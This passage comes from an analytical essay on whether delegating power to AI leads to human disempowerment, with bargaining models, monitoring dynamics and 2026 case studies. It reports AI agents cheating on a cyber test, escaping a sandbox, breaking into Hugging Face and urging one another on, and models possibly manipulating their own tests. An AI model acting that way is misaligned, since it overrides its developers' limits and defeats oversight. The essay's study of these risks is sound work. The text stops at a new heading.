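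This is almost the reverse of Adelstein's compromise, which gives AI the distant future and leaves people their own neighbourhood. Redwood Research would have AI handle the emergency and leave the distant future to people. But these choices overlap, because by the time people decided how to govern the Earth, AI systems would already have chosen which risks to run and which rivals to bargain with.

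Redwood's rough target is for AI systems to be as safe as a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers doing the same work. The systems would have to stay that safe while thousands or hundreds of thousands of copies worked at perhaps 50 times human speed. At that speed, each copy would do nearly 17 years of work in four months. The first systems could be imperfect as long as they were good enough to make their successors better, which the post calls a "Basin of Good Deference". The post's author is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but doesn't know how hard it is to reach.

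The post recommends deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the task requires, because smarter ones are more likely to scheme and harder to control. Its author guesses that, with a good start and about a month's lead over rivals, the systems would have more than a 90% chance of managing the risks. But most of the post assumes that somebody has already ruled out scheming, which it describes as a large fraction of the difficulty.

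### Handing power back

Cleo Nardo, in *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, expects people to be busy after a handover. AI systems would show them proposals for the future, ask what they thought and revise the proposals. People would also try to become wiser, by talking and reading rather than by letting AI alter their minds. Nardo thinks the systems in charge should have modest aims and put off things like expanding into space until they understand human values better. Such a handover could be temporary, so Nardo advises keeping human institutions in place.

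The institutions also have to work. *proving human fallback before ai runs the system*, a post about industries such as chemicals and healthcare, contrasts real human fallback with plans that exist only in slide decks. In a factory with real fallback, clear triggers determine when AI must hand back control, and everyone knows who can shut it off. Staff have practised switching to manual operation, and managers have watched them run the plant safely without AI.

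The appliance firm could test its fallback by switching the system off for one week a year and letting the directors run everything. They would probably make worse decisions that week and lose money. A rival that skipped the test would avoid that loss, so the test could disappear for the same reason as the monthly review.

Even a well-rehearsed board could take back only what the system was willing to return or what the board could still seize. The AI-written critique of Adelstein's essay argued that no legal process could force vastly more intelligent systems to give up infrastructure they controlled. If that is right, a constitutional convention would protect people while AI systems were weak or loyal, but would fail if the systems became both powerful and disloyal, when people would need it most.

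### What people lose even when the decisions are good

Adelstein doubts that self-government matters much apart from its results. He points out that we let elected representatives decide for us, don't let children vote, and don't think the public must approve cancer treatments. He adds that if digital minds are conscious and come to vastly outnumber people, keeping AI out of politics could disenfranchise far more beings than it protects. But voters can remove their representatives, and children get the vote when they grow up, so neither example shows that people would accept giving up authority for good.

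Some readers on Forethought's site thought he had missed the value of freedom itself. One quoted the Chinese philosopher Chuang Tzu on the marsh pheasant, which has to walk a hundred steps for a drink but wouldn't want to live in a cage, even if its keeper treated it like a king. Another distinguished control over your own life from control over society. This reader wrote that most people have hardly any political power now and might live more freely under a benevolent ruler. That seems right about daily life, but they would have no protection if the ruler changed.

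It is also unclear whether anyone would freely agree to hand over power. The argument for deferring to AI in a hurry rests partly on competition, and Redwood Research warns that, as time runs out, deferring may beat the alternatives even when it is extremely risky. Adelstein also expects competition to favour handing over power, whatever people would prefer.

When the two appliance firms dropped their monthly reviews, both boards voted for it. The votes show that each board preferred to delegate once its rival had done so, but not that either wanted both firms to delegate. One way to find out would be to ask what each board would do if an enforceable agreement bound every rival to wait. Directors would still hand over power if they believed, as Davidson does, that a well-aligned system would decide better than they could. But a government that gave AI command of its army only because its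 neighbour had done so would take it back under such an agreement.

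## Would perfectly aligned AI remove the risk?

The appliance firm's AI system might be perfectly aligned with its largest shareholder, its board, the company itself or everyone the company affects. These would have very different consequences for someone who lives downstream of the factory. Davidson's view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is that people would lose power only to misaligned AI or to a few other people. One reply agreed if "aligned" means carrying out what all of humanity would want on reflection, but disagreed if it means only doing what the developer wants and approves of, which is closer to how most people use the word.

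Suppose that every AI system always tries to do what its principal wants but can still make mistakes, and that companies and states keep competing. Who could still lose power would depend on who the principals are.

### An aligned AI for each person

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in the 2025 online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* that people wouldn't lose control altogether if one-to-one alignment worked and required few resources. Like Shulman and Davidson, he expected them to ask their AI systems for advice and avoid any arrangement that would leave no human in control. He thought this would take little cooperation, because each person's system could pursue wealth and influence as hard as its rivals, spend a tiny part of the proceeds on keeping its owner alive, and let the owner decide later what to do with the rest.

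Greenblatt claimed only that the surviving humans would still direct the machines. He thought power might become extremely unequal and industry might destroy most of the natural world. He even found it fairly plausible that more than half of all people would die in conflicts while AI was advancing fastest.

David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, worried more about people who own little. He imagined monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city, some with honest human advocates. The advocates see the danger coming, but they can't earn as much as people who work only for themselves, and the city keeps bidding for the forest. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell, and then go broke paying rent.

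Even with a perfectly loyal AI adviser, a retired assembly worker could become unable to live on her income. Suppose she has £200,000, which earns her £10,000 a year, and her rent, food and electricity cost £8,000 a year. If demand for land and power from automated factories and data centres raises those costs to £24,000, her adviser can't make £10,000 cover them. A good adviser might have moved her savings into land beforehand, but many people have no savings.

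Duvenaud's city also contains people and governments that don't care about monkeys. If every AI system works for some person, the retired worker is competing with other people's systems, so she could lose nearly everything while humans keep power.

Loyal AI systems might also fail to get their owners out of a race. In the game of the two companies, each company still lost even with perfect alignment. Duvenaud thought the open question was whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. He pictured an arms race between towns in which the towns' brilliant AI diplomats start competing to make threats they can't take back, instead of ending the race.

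Another participant pointed out that advice works only if people take it. If half the relevant officials let their systems negotiate a treaty to preserve human oversight and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues. People also have conflicting wishes. Someone may want to be safe in twenty years but not want to think about it today, and a system that respects the second wish is still obeying them. Developers could train systems to favour people's long-term wishes, but then the developers would be choosing which wishes count.

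### Owners and officials

The people who own or command AI systems will probably decide what those systems aim for. If most income then goes to human owners, as Davidson expected, everyone else could lose any way to make those owners listen.

Greenblatt thought the owners could easily afford to keep everyone alive, because feeding humanity costs about 1% of world output today and would cost a smaller share of a much larger economy. One reader replied that feeding people is a low standard, since letting everyone live as comfortably as they do now would take roughly all of today's output. The reader also compared two firms that each spend $10,000 a month. One pays a person $5,000 and spends the rest on five AI workers, each as productive as a person. The other runs ten AI workers and employs nobody. An investor would choose the second, since it gets the output of ten workers for the same money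 that gets the first firm the output of six.

Greenblatt agreed that people might quickly lose their jobs, and said the typical person shouldn't find his argument reassuring. He argued that some people would keep control and could cheaply support everyone else. Everyone else would then depend on the goodwill of the people in control.

Duvenaud has suggested that owners and rulers could lose their position too. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he pointed out that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who had once held absolute power became figureheads.

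But neither group had the help that Greenblatt and Davidson assume. A loyal adviser who understood the economy better than anyone would have told a duke to buy cotton mills. Kings gave way partly because they depended on people who could refuse them, and a ruler with obedient machines would depend on people much less. The examples show that owning a lot at the start isn't enough to stay dominant, but they are weaker evidence that owners with excellent advice would fall.

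### Firms and states

Kulveit replied to Greenblatt that mostly institutions, rather than individuals, develop and deploy AI, and that institutions tend to preserve themselves and to serve people much less well than they seem to. If AI systems are aligned with these institutions, the institutions could keep power for longer than people do.

Suppose the appliance firm's directors tell their system to secure the firm's long-term growth. Ten years later they want to close a profitable factory that poisons the river, and the system refuses because closing it would slow growth. In this case even the directors could lose power, since none of them wanted the firm to grow regardless of the harm.

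Greenblatt thought the people who run organisations would be too shrewd to put such a system in charge. They would want AI that answered to them, or was at least honest with them, and shareholders could vote to change its aims. If a few organisations did escape control, the courts and everyone else's advisers could contain them. Kulveit answered that leaders are less free than this assumes. A chief executive or prime minister gets money and status for serving the institution, often without noticing the exchange.

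Kulveit also doubted that today's AI systems are aligned with individuals, or that anyone is seriously trying to make them so. He asked who the "we" that consults AI would be. He imagined a polite assistant that confirms people are gradually losing power and need to massively reform the government, but says it can't legally advise on this and offers mental health advice instead. People might rely on such an assistant anyway. Duvenaud expects that people will sometimes notice AI systems' biases but still find these systems the most trustworthy source, much as they do with Wikipedia.

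A co-author of the paper described a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI system while officials disagree about whether it should care about world peace or the national interest. Rival factions keep editing its instructions until it pursues the growth of one part of the state, and everyone else is permanently shut out. Greenblatt accepted this version of the problem, agreeing that infighting could cause a catastrophe if it left AI with an aim seriously at odds with humanity's.

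The remaining disagreement is whether anyone would have both the power and the wish to change the system's aims. That seems likely in a company with one dominant shareholder. But a ministry has no owner, and its ministers inherit systems that other people chose, so Kulveit's worry is more convincing for states than for companies.

### Humanity's considered interests

An AI system could instead aim at what people in general would want if they knew the facts and had thought carefully. People might still stop making the big decisions, as Adelstein proposes, but the system would look after everyone. People whose present wishes it overruled could lose out, and everyone would lose if it misjudged what people would want.

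Kulveit took the second danger seriously. He thought a system that starts with a person's conflicting values and keeps reasoning from them could end up almost anywhere, including somewhere very bad. He admitted that existing systems already do a good deal of this and that the results sometimes seem surprisingly sane. Another participant suggested ordering AI not to follow its reasoning to conclusions in which people are tortured or killed. That would rule out the worst mistakes, but it wouldn't do much to prevent a comfortable future that people would not have chosen.

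Developers also have little reason to build such a system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) point out in *Misalignment or misuse?* that companies can charge more for AI that serves its paying users, and that both companies and states have reasons to train systems that put their developers' interests first.

### A faster successor

David Krueger, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose control even if their AI systems tried to do exactly what they asked. A loyal system might tell its owner that it could build a successor with only a 90% chance of being aligned, but that the successor would beat the competition if it was. An owner who expects to go out of business otherwise may well accept. If the risks are independent, the chance that every successor is aligned falls to 59% after five accepted offers and 35% after ten.

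Krueger illustrated the pressure with two teams of people and AI. Only the team with more power at the end of the week survives. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. Krueger predicted that the first team would survive, but its people would no longer be in power.

Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and changed the example to two AI companies. Company A only wants its AI systems and their descendants to have power. Company B wants its people to control as much as possible. B starts anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with every gap equally likely. If alignment is solved, B's system can compete just as hard as A's and let B's people decide how to use what it wins, so B has almost a 50% chance of coming out ahead.

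If alignment isn't solved, B might stop for a month to work on it, with a 50% chance of success. B then wins only if the work succeeds and it started more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time, so its chance of winning falls to one in six. Greenblatt thought a one-off sacrifice like this might be enough, whereas he took Krueger to expect that safety would require further sacrifices at every step. Krueger also thought that people would have to check even a perfectly aligned system before trusting it, and that anyone willing to skip the expensive checks would win.

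One researcher, replying to a summary of the paper, argued that correctable ("corrigible") AI would prevent the drift. On this view, such a system is more like a prosthetic leg than a servant, because it takes its owner further while the owner still does the walking. Directors with corrigible AI would think faster themselves, so they could notice that they were losing control and reverse course.

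Correctability addresses the worry about drift better than it addresses Krueger's gamble, since a misaligned successor might refuse correction. Two boards with correctable systems could still race each other, and the paper doubts that even fully aligned personal systems would reliably solve that problem. The researcher who proposed correctable AI acknowledged that it is still at the conceptual stage.

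### How better alignment could help a tyrant

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma about AI that can do every kind of intellectual work much better than people can. If the AI is misaligned, it may try to take power from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal. If it is aligned, the people it obeys could use it to dominate everyone else. A system that always accepts correction will also accept it from a dictator. A would-be tyrant can't carry out a long plan with a misaligned system that doesn't follow it, so successful alignment would remove an obstacle to tyranny.

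Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think the dilemma might be escapable. Alignment protects only the people whose goals the system is meant to share, but developers could in principle include everyone with a moral claim. A system might also be aligned enough not to seize power but not aligned enough to serve a conspiracy for years. However, a partly aligned system might instead help with a single catastrophic attack and later turn on its users.

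It also matters whether a system adapts when its principals change their minds. One aligned only with their present goals is harder to redirect towards something terrible, but it becomes misaligned once those goals change.

In practice, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect many alignment methods to raise the risk of misuse. Developers commonly train a model to produce the kinds of answers that people rate highly. The same method can train a harmful model, and a little further training can undo a harmless model's safeguards. A highly capable system that wanted to resist misuse would mostly succeed, but its owners would then be less able to correct it when they had good reason to.

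Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and their evidence covers only a few methods in a field that changes quickly. Outside technical work, they find less conflict between reducing misalignment and reducing misuse. Slowing a race between developers, for instance, should reduce both risks.

### How much AI would have to care

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks what would keep people at least as well off as they were before AI. In this preprint, "alignment" means how much weight an AI gives to the wellbeing of people in general, compared with a goal of its own. A system perfectly loyal to the appliance firm's directors could have no alignment in this sense if the directors didn't care about anyone else.

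In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources. If people get a share *x*, their wellbeing is

1 − e^(−*sx*)

where *s* is how productive AI makes the resources. Before AI, people have everything and *s* is 1, so their wellbeing is about 0.632. If AI makes resources ten times as productive, a tenth of them gives people the same 0.632.

AI that cares nothing about people will leave them a tenth of the resources only if they have leverage over it. One source of leverage is supplying something the AI needs. If AI could achieve 80% of its output without people, their cooperation is worth up to 20% of the resources, so a deal that gives them a tenth is possible. If it could achieve 95%, their cooperation is worth only 5%, and no such deal is possible. Horses and mules had this kind of leverage over American farmers until tractors arrived, and then most of the animals disappeared.

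People could also threaten to do damage. If they could destroy 6% of what AI could produce, that and the 5% would be just enough to secure their tenth. But if AI became ten times more capable and the damage stayed the same, they could destroy only 0.6%. Mohseni adds that AI held to a deal by threats alone would do better without people, so this wouldn't be a partnership that benefits both.

Even with leverage, people may get a bad deal. AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give them only enough resources to keep them working. If 5% of the resources were enough, their wellbeing would be about 0.39, assuming they would get even less without an agreement.

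### Why the required alignment rises

Once AI needs nothing from people and has nothing to fear from them, only care is left. Mohseni proves that its alignment, *α*, must then be at least

*α* ≥ *κx* / (*κx* + 0.632)

where *κ* is capability, or how much AI achieves with one unit of resources, and *x* is now the share people need. An *α* of 0 means that AI cares only about its own goal, and 1 means that it cares only about people.

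At capability 10, AI gives up 1 unit of its own goal by leaving people a tenth of the resources, and they get 0.632 units of wellbeing. The required alignment is therefore at least 1/1.632, or 0.61. It rises to at least 0.94 at capability 100 and at least 0.99 at 1,000. If AI has all the bargaining power, the required alignment is 0.73 at capability 10 and 0.996 at 1,000.

These numbers depend on the units in which the model measures wellbeing and output, so 0.99 can't serve as a threshold for a real system. The more important result is that the requirement approaches 1. This result depends above all on AI having insatiable goals, meaning that it can always use more resources and that each extra unit becomes ever more valuable to it compared with what the unit would do for people. If AI could get enough of what it wanted, the requirement would stop rising.

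The requirement also stops rising if AI makes people's resources more productive as quickly as it becomes more capable. With productivity and capability both at 1,000, people need only a thousandth as many resources, and the requirement is 0.61 again. Mohseni replies that people need land, food and energy, and that technology can reduce those needs only up to a point.

The argument has other assumptions that Mohseni states without proving. One is that as AI becomes more capable, it also becomes more independent of people, harder for them to hurt, better at bargaining and more able to hurt them. This might not hold if new kinds of work keep people necessary. Another is that AI can't get everything it wants without taking something from people. If it could, people would keep what they had.

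If people also value being able to correct AI, they need it to be somewhat aligned even when its goals are limited. Suppose people give equal weight to control and consumption, and AI would lose all it has achieved if they corrected it. If correction would work half the time, AI needs an alignment of at least 0.5 to accept it. If correction would work 90% of the time, AI needs at least 0.64. This weakens the hope that correctable AI would prevent the drift, because the better the controls work, the more AI has to care about people to accept them.

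### Staying aligned

AI systems that start out aligned may not stay that way as people copy and modify them. In Mohseni's model of selection, variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep, so an aligned variant that gives people 10% of its resources grows more slowly than one that gives them nothing. If monitors catch 30% of misaligned variants and take half of their resources, the expected penalty is 15%. That is more than the 10% that aligned variants give away, so the misaligned ones die out. If monitors catch only 10% of them, the expected penalty is 5%, and the misaligned variants spread.

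Using AI systems as the monitors is riskier, because some of them may be misaligned too. In the same example, when the monitors come from the population they watch, misaligned variants die out if they make up less than a third of it. Above a third, there are too few honest monitors, and the misaligned variants take over.

Selection can also work in people's favour. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that share software and hardware, so that one fault can disable many at once. If people first repair the systems that have helped them, helping people works as insurance, and alignment can spread even though it slows growth in normal times. This effect depends on people being able to tell which systems are helpful, and it weakens as AI learns to repair itself. The model gives good reason to doubt that competition always favours misaligned systems,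 but the protection disappears in the circumstances that worry Mohseni most.

### Who enforces the rules

Some groups have more leverage over AI than others. Mohseni shows that if AI needs something that several similar groups could supply, it can make them compete until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. A small group that controls something irreplaceable, such as the supply of chips, does much better. In one of Mohseni's examples, such a group stays above its old standard of living until AI is nearly independent of humans, even if AI cares about nobody. Everyone else needs highly aligned AI much earlier to stay above theirs.

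If AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, Mohseni replaces it in the model with the people who control it. Alignment then measures how much those people care about everyone else. Perfect one-to-one alignment doesn't make them care more, so the retired assembly worker is no safer unless they care about her.

Laws might protect people. Salib and Goldstein, whom Mohseni discusses, share Barnett's hope that legal rights would give AI systems a reason to trade with people. Mohseni objects that the gains from this trade vanish once AI no longer needs people. Penalties work for longer, but only if they stay large compared with what AI can produce.

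A law could still bind AI after people had lost all their leverage, but something other than people would have to enforce it. Mohseni sees two possibilities, another AI system or a constraint built into the AI itself. The first depends on how much the enforcing AI cares about people, and the second is a form of alignment. Suppose the appliance firm's town passes a law guaranteeing every household clean water. Human inspectors can enforce it while the firm still needs a licence, workers or customers from the town. Once the firm can do without all of these, the town needs either an AI inspector that cares whether people have water or a factory system that won't poison the river.

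## What the record of delegation to AI shows so far

Suppose the appliance firm's directors find out that their AI system has been hiding bad orders from them. If handing power to AI is mainly a coordination failure, they will bring back the monthly review for a while, lose contracts to firms that don't have one, and drop it again. If it is mainly an alignment failure, they should take the decisions back whatever their rivals do, and the lasting danger will come from misbehaviour they don't detect. If it requires both failures, they should hold back from delegating out of fear of the system, but only until it seems to improve. If handing over power is not a failure at all, people who delegate should mostly be glad they did.

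The record can test these predictions only in part. Every AI system in use is imperfectly aligned, and every company that builds the most capable ones has rivals, so the effects of misalignment and competition are hard to separate. Nobody has yet observed what competition does to people whose AI systems reliably try to do what they want, which is the case Critch and Christiano disagreed about. The record can still show how companies and individuals treat systems they have some reason to distrust.

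### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

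On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy with one that dropped the pledge. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

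Critch's boards reasoned in much the same way, and no other event in the record fits the coordination explanation so well. Anthropic even spelled out when it would still wait. If it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would have one soon, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, but only while it believed it had a significant lead. If it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model could make that argument, it would delay until its own precautions were as good as theirs. It made no such promise for a close race against careless rivals. (These are the terms of the February version. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May.)

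There are several reasons not to read too much into this. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the pledge because of a loss it expected, and nobody can check whether its rivals would have overtaken it. A company that only wanted to keep selling would also have said that its competitors left it no choice. And the original promise may have been weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

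Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the new version of its policy that would apply even to a company with no competitors. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. By the time longer laboratory trials finish, more powerful models are available. Some of the security that the old policy might have required is beyond any single company, and Anthropic cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, that called the highest standard "currently not possible".

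Competition hasn't worn away every safeguard, either. Within months of the 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger protections against people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons, which it considered a reasonable burden, and some other companies built similar filters. Developers kept and even copied the safeguards that burdened them little, but Anthropic gave up the one that might have lost it its place among the leading developers. The two companies in the earlier game behave in roughly the same way.

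### How much of its research Anthropic delegates

The February policy also covered the danger of an AI company handing trust to its own systems. Anthropic described systems that staff rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could tamper with the training of their own successors. It expected to be able to argue that its models wouldn't do this, but said it couldn't guarantee it, because AI might learn to detect and manipulate the tests.

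On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. A Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gave the starting point as 1% in March. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a brief, general request while a person supervises. Anthropic rated its work by reviewing internal records such as messages on Slack, its workplace chat system.

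More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5. Anthropic acknowledged using its own models to make the ratings, and no outsider has published a check of them. The definition is also vague, because "a person supervises" could mean reading every line or glancing at the result.

There is some evidence about which kind of failure is likely. By June, human review of code had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose an engineer used to spend eight hours writing a program and a colleague two hours reviewing it. If Claude writes the program in half an hour, the job takes two and a half hours instead of ten, and review takes up four-fifths of that time. The easiest way to go faster is then to review less. The appliance firm's directors reached the same point when the monthly meeting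 became the slowest part of running the firm.

Anthropic has added automatic checks. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at once. A monitoring system screened each action before it happened and blocked more than 20,000 of over a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People saw about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. The people who set the tasks presumably noticed some problems too, but machines did most of the systematic monitoring.

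The 26% figure fits either explanation. Even a company with no competitors would want Claude to do its research, so the rise may show only that Claude became more useful. The rise does show that Anthropic didn't consider the remaining misalignment a reason to hold back. Because the comparison covers only two dates, it can't show whether that summer's incidents temporarily slowed the trend.

Anthropic was also calling for the whole industry to slow down. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay arguing for this five days before the figure came out. A company caught in a coordination failure would delegate more while asking everyone to delegate less, but so would a company that wanted a slowdown mainly because it would apply to its competitors.

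### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It ran them on isolated virtual computers, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models found flaws in OpenAI's own research systems and used them to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took a limited amount of private data.

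OpenAI's account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that the agents were trying to cheat on a test called ExploitGym. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents working separately had begun leaving each other notes on an improvised message board, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198. Most of the agents had already gotten the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the test also checked how an agent got its answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

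OpenAI did not want the agents to do any of this, so they were misaligned in Christiano's sense, and their misalignment did not require a rival company. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that OpenAI itself had concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

The agents also led one another astray. One agent worked out that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and stopped. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first resumed as if it had permission. Others refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Sourbut and colleagues had pointed out that watching delegates act alone doesn't show how they will behave together. Testing the first agent alone might have shown that it respected the limits of its task.

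People had several chances to stop the break-in. An OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know what the board meant. They repaired the server, which happened to wipe the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had built another one. The break-in began in the following days, and OpenAI's security monitoring didn't raise an alarm until 19 July. OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

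Nothing published so far shows that competition caused these lapses, though a company in less of a hurry might have stopped the tests in May. OpenAI blamed poor escalation and gaps in its monitoring and didn't mention its rivals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the incident, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The explanation of what went wrong in May and June therefore relies largely on OpenAI's own account.

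The incident is strong evidence that capable agents can be badly misaligned, but weaker evidence about takeover by delegation. OpenAI had not knowingly given the agents access to Hugging Face or to its own administrators' accounts. The agents took that access themselves, which makes this an active loss of control. OpenAI's part was a trust handoff, because it relied on an isolated computer to contain agents it had asked to find ways into computers.

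### How long the caution lasted

OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models it planned to release. On 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold while it tested smaller ones and tightened security. The large run started on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, a September 2026 post by OpenAI. That was 39 days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents.

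This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the coordination view. No agreement obliged Google or Anthropic to wait, and OpenAI reported that the work had caused significant costs and delays to its research. Earlier in the year, Semafor had reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought no single company could slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI did slow down, although a delay of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

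Training resumed with more checks than before. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT‑5.6 Sol, one of its public models, use tools in training or evaluation. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. But OpenAI eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown with no human involved, and it is investing in using its own models to test its defences. So part of its answer to untrustworthy agents is to delegate more to other AI systems. This may be the only practical option, because people can't keep up with thousands of agents, but the automated monitors eventually failed in Christiano's story about sensors and auditors.

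Despite the new controls, an agent in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions on 20 September, 23 days after the large run began, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT‑6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

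Visible misalignment made OpenAI delegate less, at least to its own unreleased models. The first retreat lasted weeks and ended when OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough, which turned out to be too early. This is roughly what we would expect if handing power to AI takes both an alignment failure and a coordination failure, since the company held back while it was afraid and went ahead once it was less afraid. The second retreat went further, and OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to sell. That gives the alignment explanation some support too, because GPT‑6.1 Astra would have come out in October if competitive pressure always outweighed caution.

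But OpenAI may have had less flattering reasons for the second retreat. Businesses may not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI might have held it back even if it cared only about sales. By mid-September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both publicly favoured a slower pace, which may have made OpenAI less worried about falling behind. The second pause is also only a few weeks old, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI will still be this careful after six months without an incident. And these pauses followed misbehaviour that somebody noticed, so a model that stayed within its scope in every test and began to exceed it a year later would have gone on sale.

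### What people ask a chatbot to decide

OpenAI and Anthropic have rivals, but people usually face no competition when they ask a chatbot about personal decisions, such as what to text an ex-boyfriend. If people hand over those decisions too, competition can't be the only reason for delegation.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. The four researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, called a person disempowered to the extent that the person holds inaccurate beliefs, makes value judgments that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. Handing over a task doesn't count by itself. For example, someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but isn't disempowered in this sense.

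A single conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort what someone believes, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. For example, Claude confirmed some users' belief that relatives or government agencies were secretly conspiring against them. In other severe cases, people let Claude decide who was right and wrong in their lives, or asked it for every word of their romantic messages, including when to send them. Moderate or severe potential appeared in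 about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up some 40% of the total.

Some conversations had clearly led to harm. In 0.048% of them, people seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, people did something against their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. One wrote that "it wasn't me". These rates are probably underestimates, because most people who regret a message don't go back and tell the chatbot. However, Sharma and colleagues warned that their classifiers make mistakes and don't give precise rates.

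If handing power to AI is not a failure, people should be pleased with the results, and at first they were. The researchers looked at a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when people had acted against their own values, often because they already regretted it. But ratings were above average when people had come away believing something false, so user satisfaction is a poor test of whether delegation went well.

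Claude may not have been misaligned in all these cases. Someone who asks for a script and gets one has what they wanted at that moment, though they may also have wanted to learn to speak for themselves. Competition between developers could contribute indirectly, because a company that trained its assistant to hand decisions back might get worse ratings than one that didn't. The researchers tested part of this with 360 artificial requests designed to tempt a model into taking over. They generated up to 32 answers to each and picked the best using a scoring model of the kind Anthropic trains to judge helpfulness and honesty. The model took over about as often in the chosen answers as in the answers overall, so the scoring did little to encourage or discourage the habit.

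In the rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment grew between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers couldn't say why. New Claude models came out around then, but people may also have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Or, as the models made fewer basic errors, people may have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations, leaving worrying ones overrepresented.

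### Cheating through a machine

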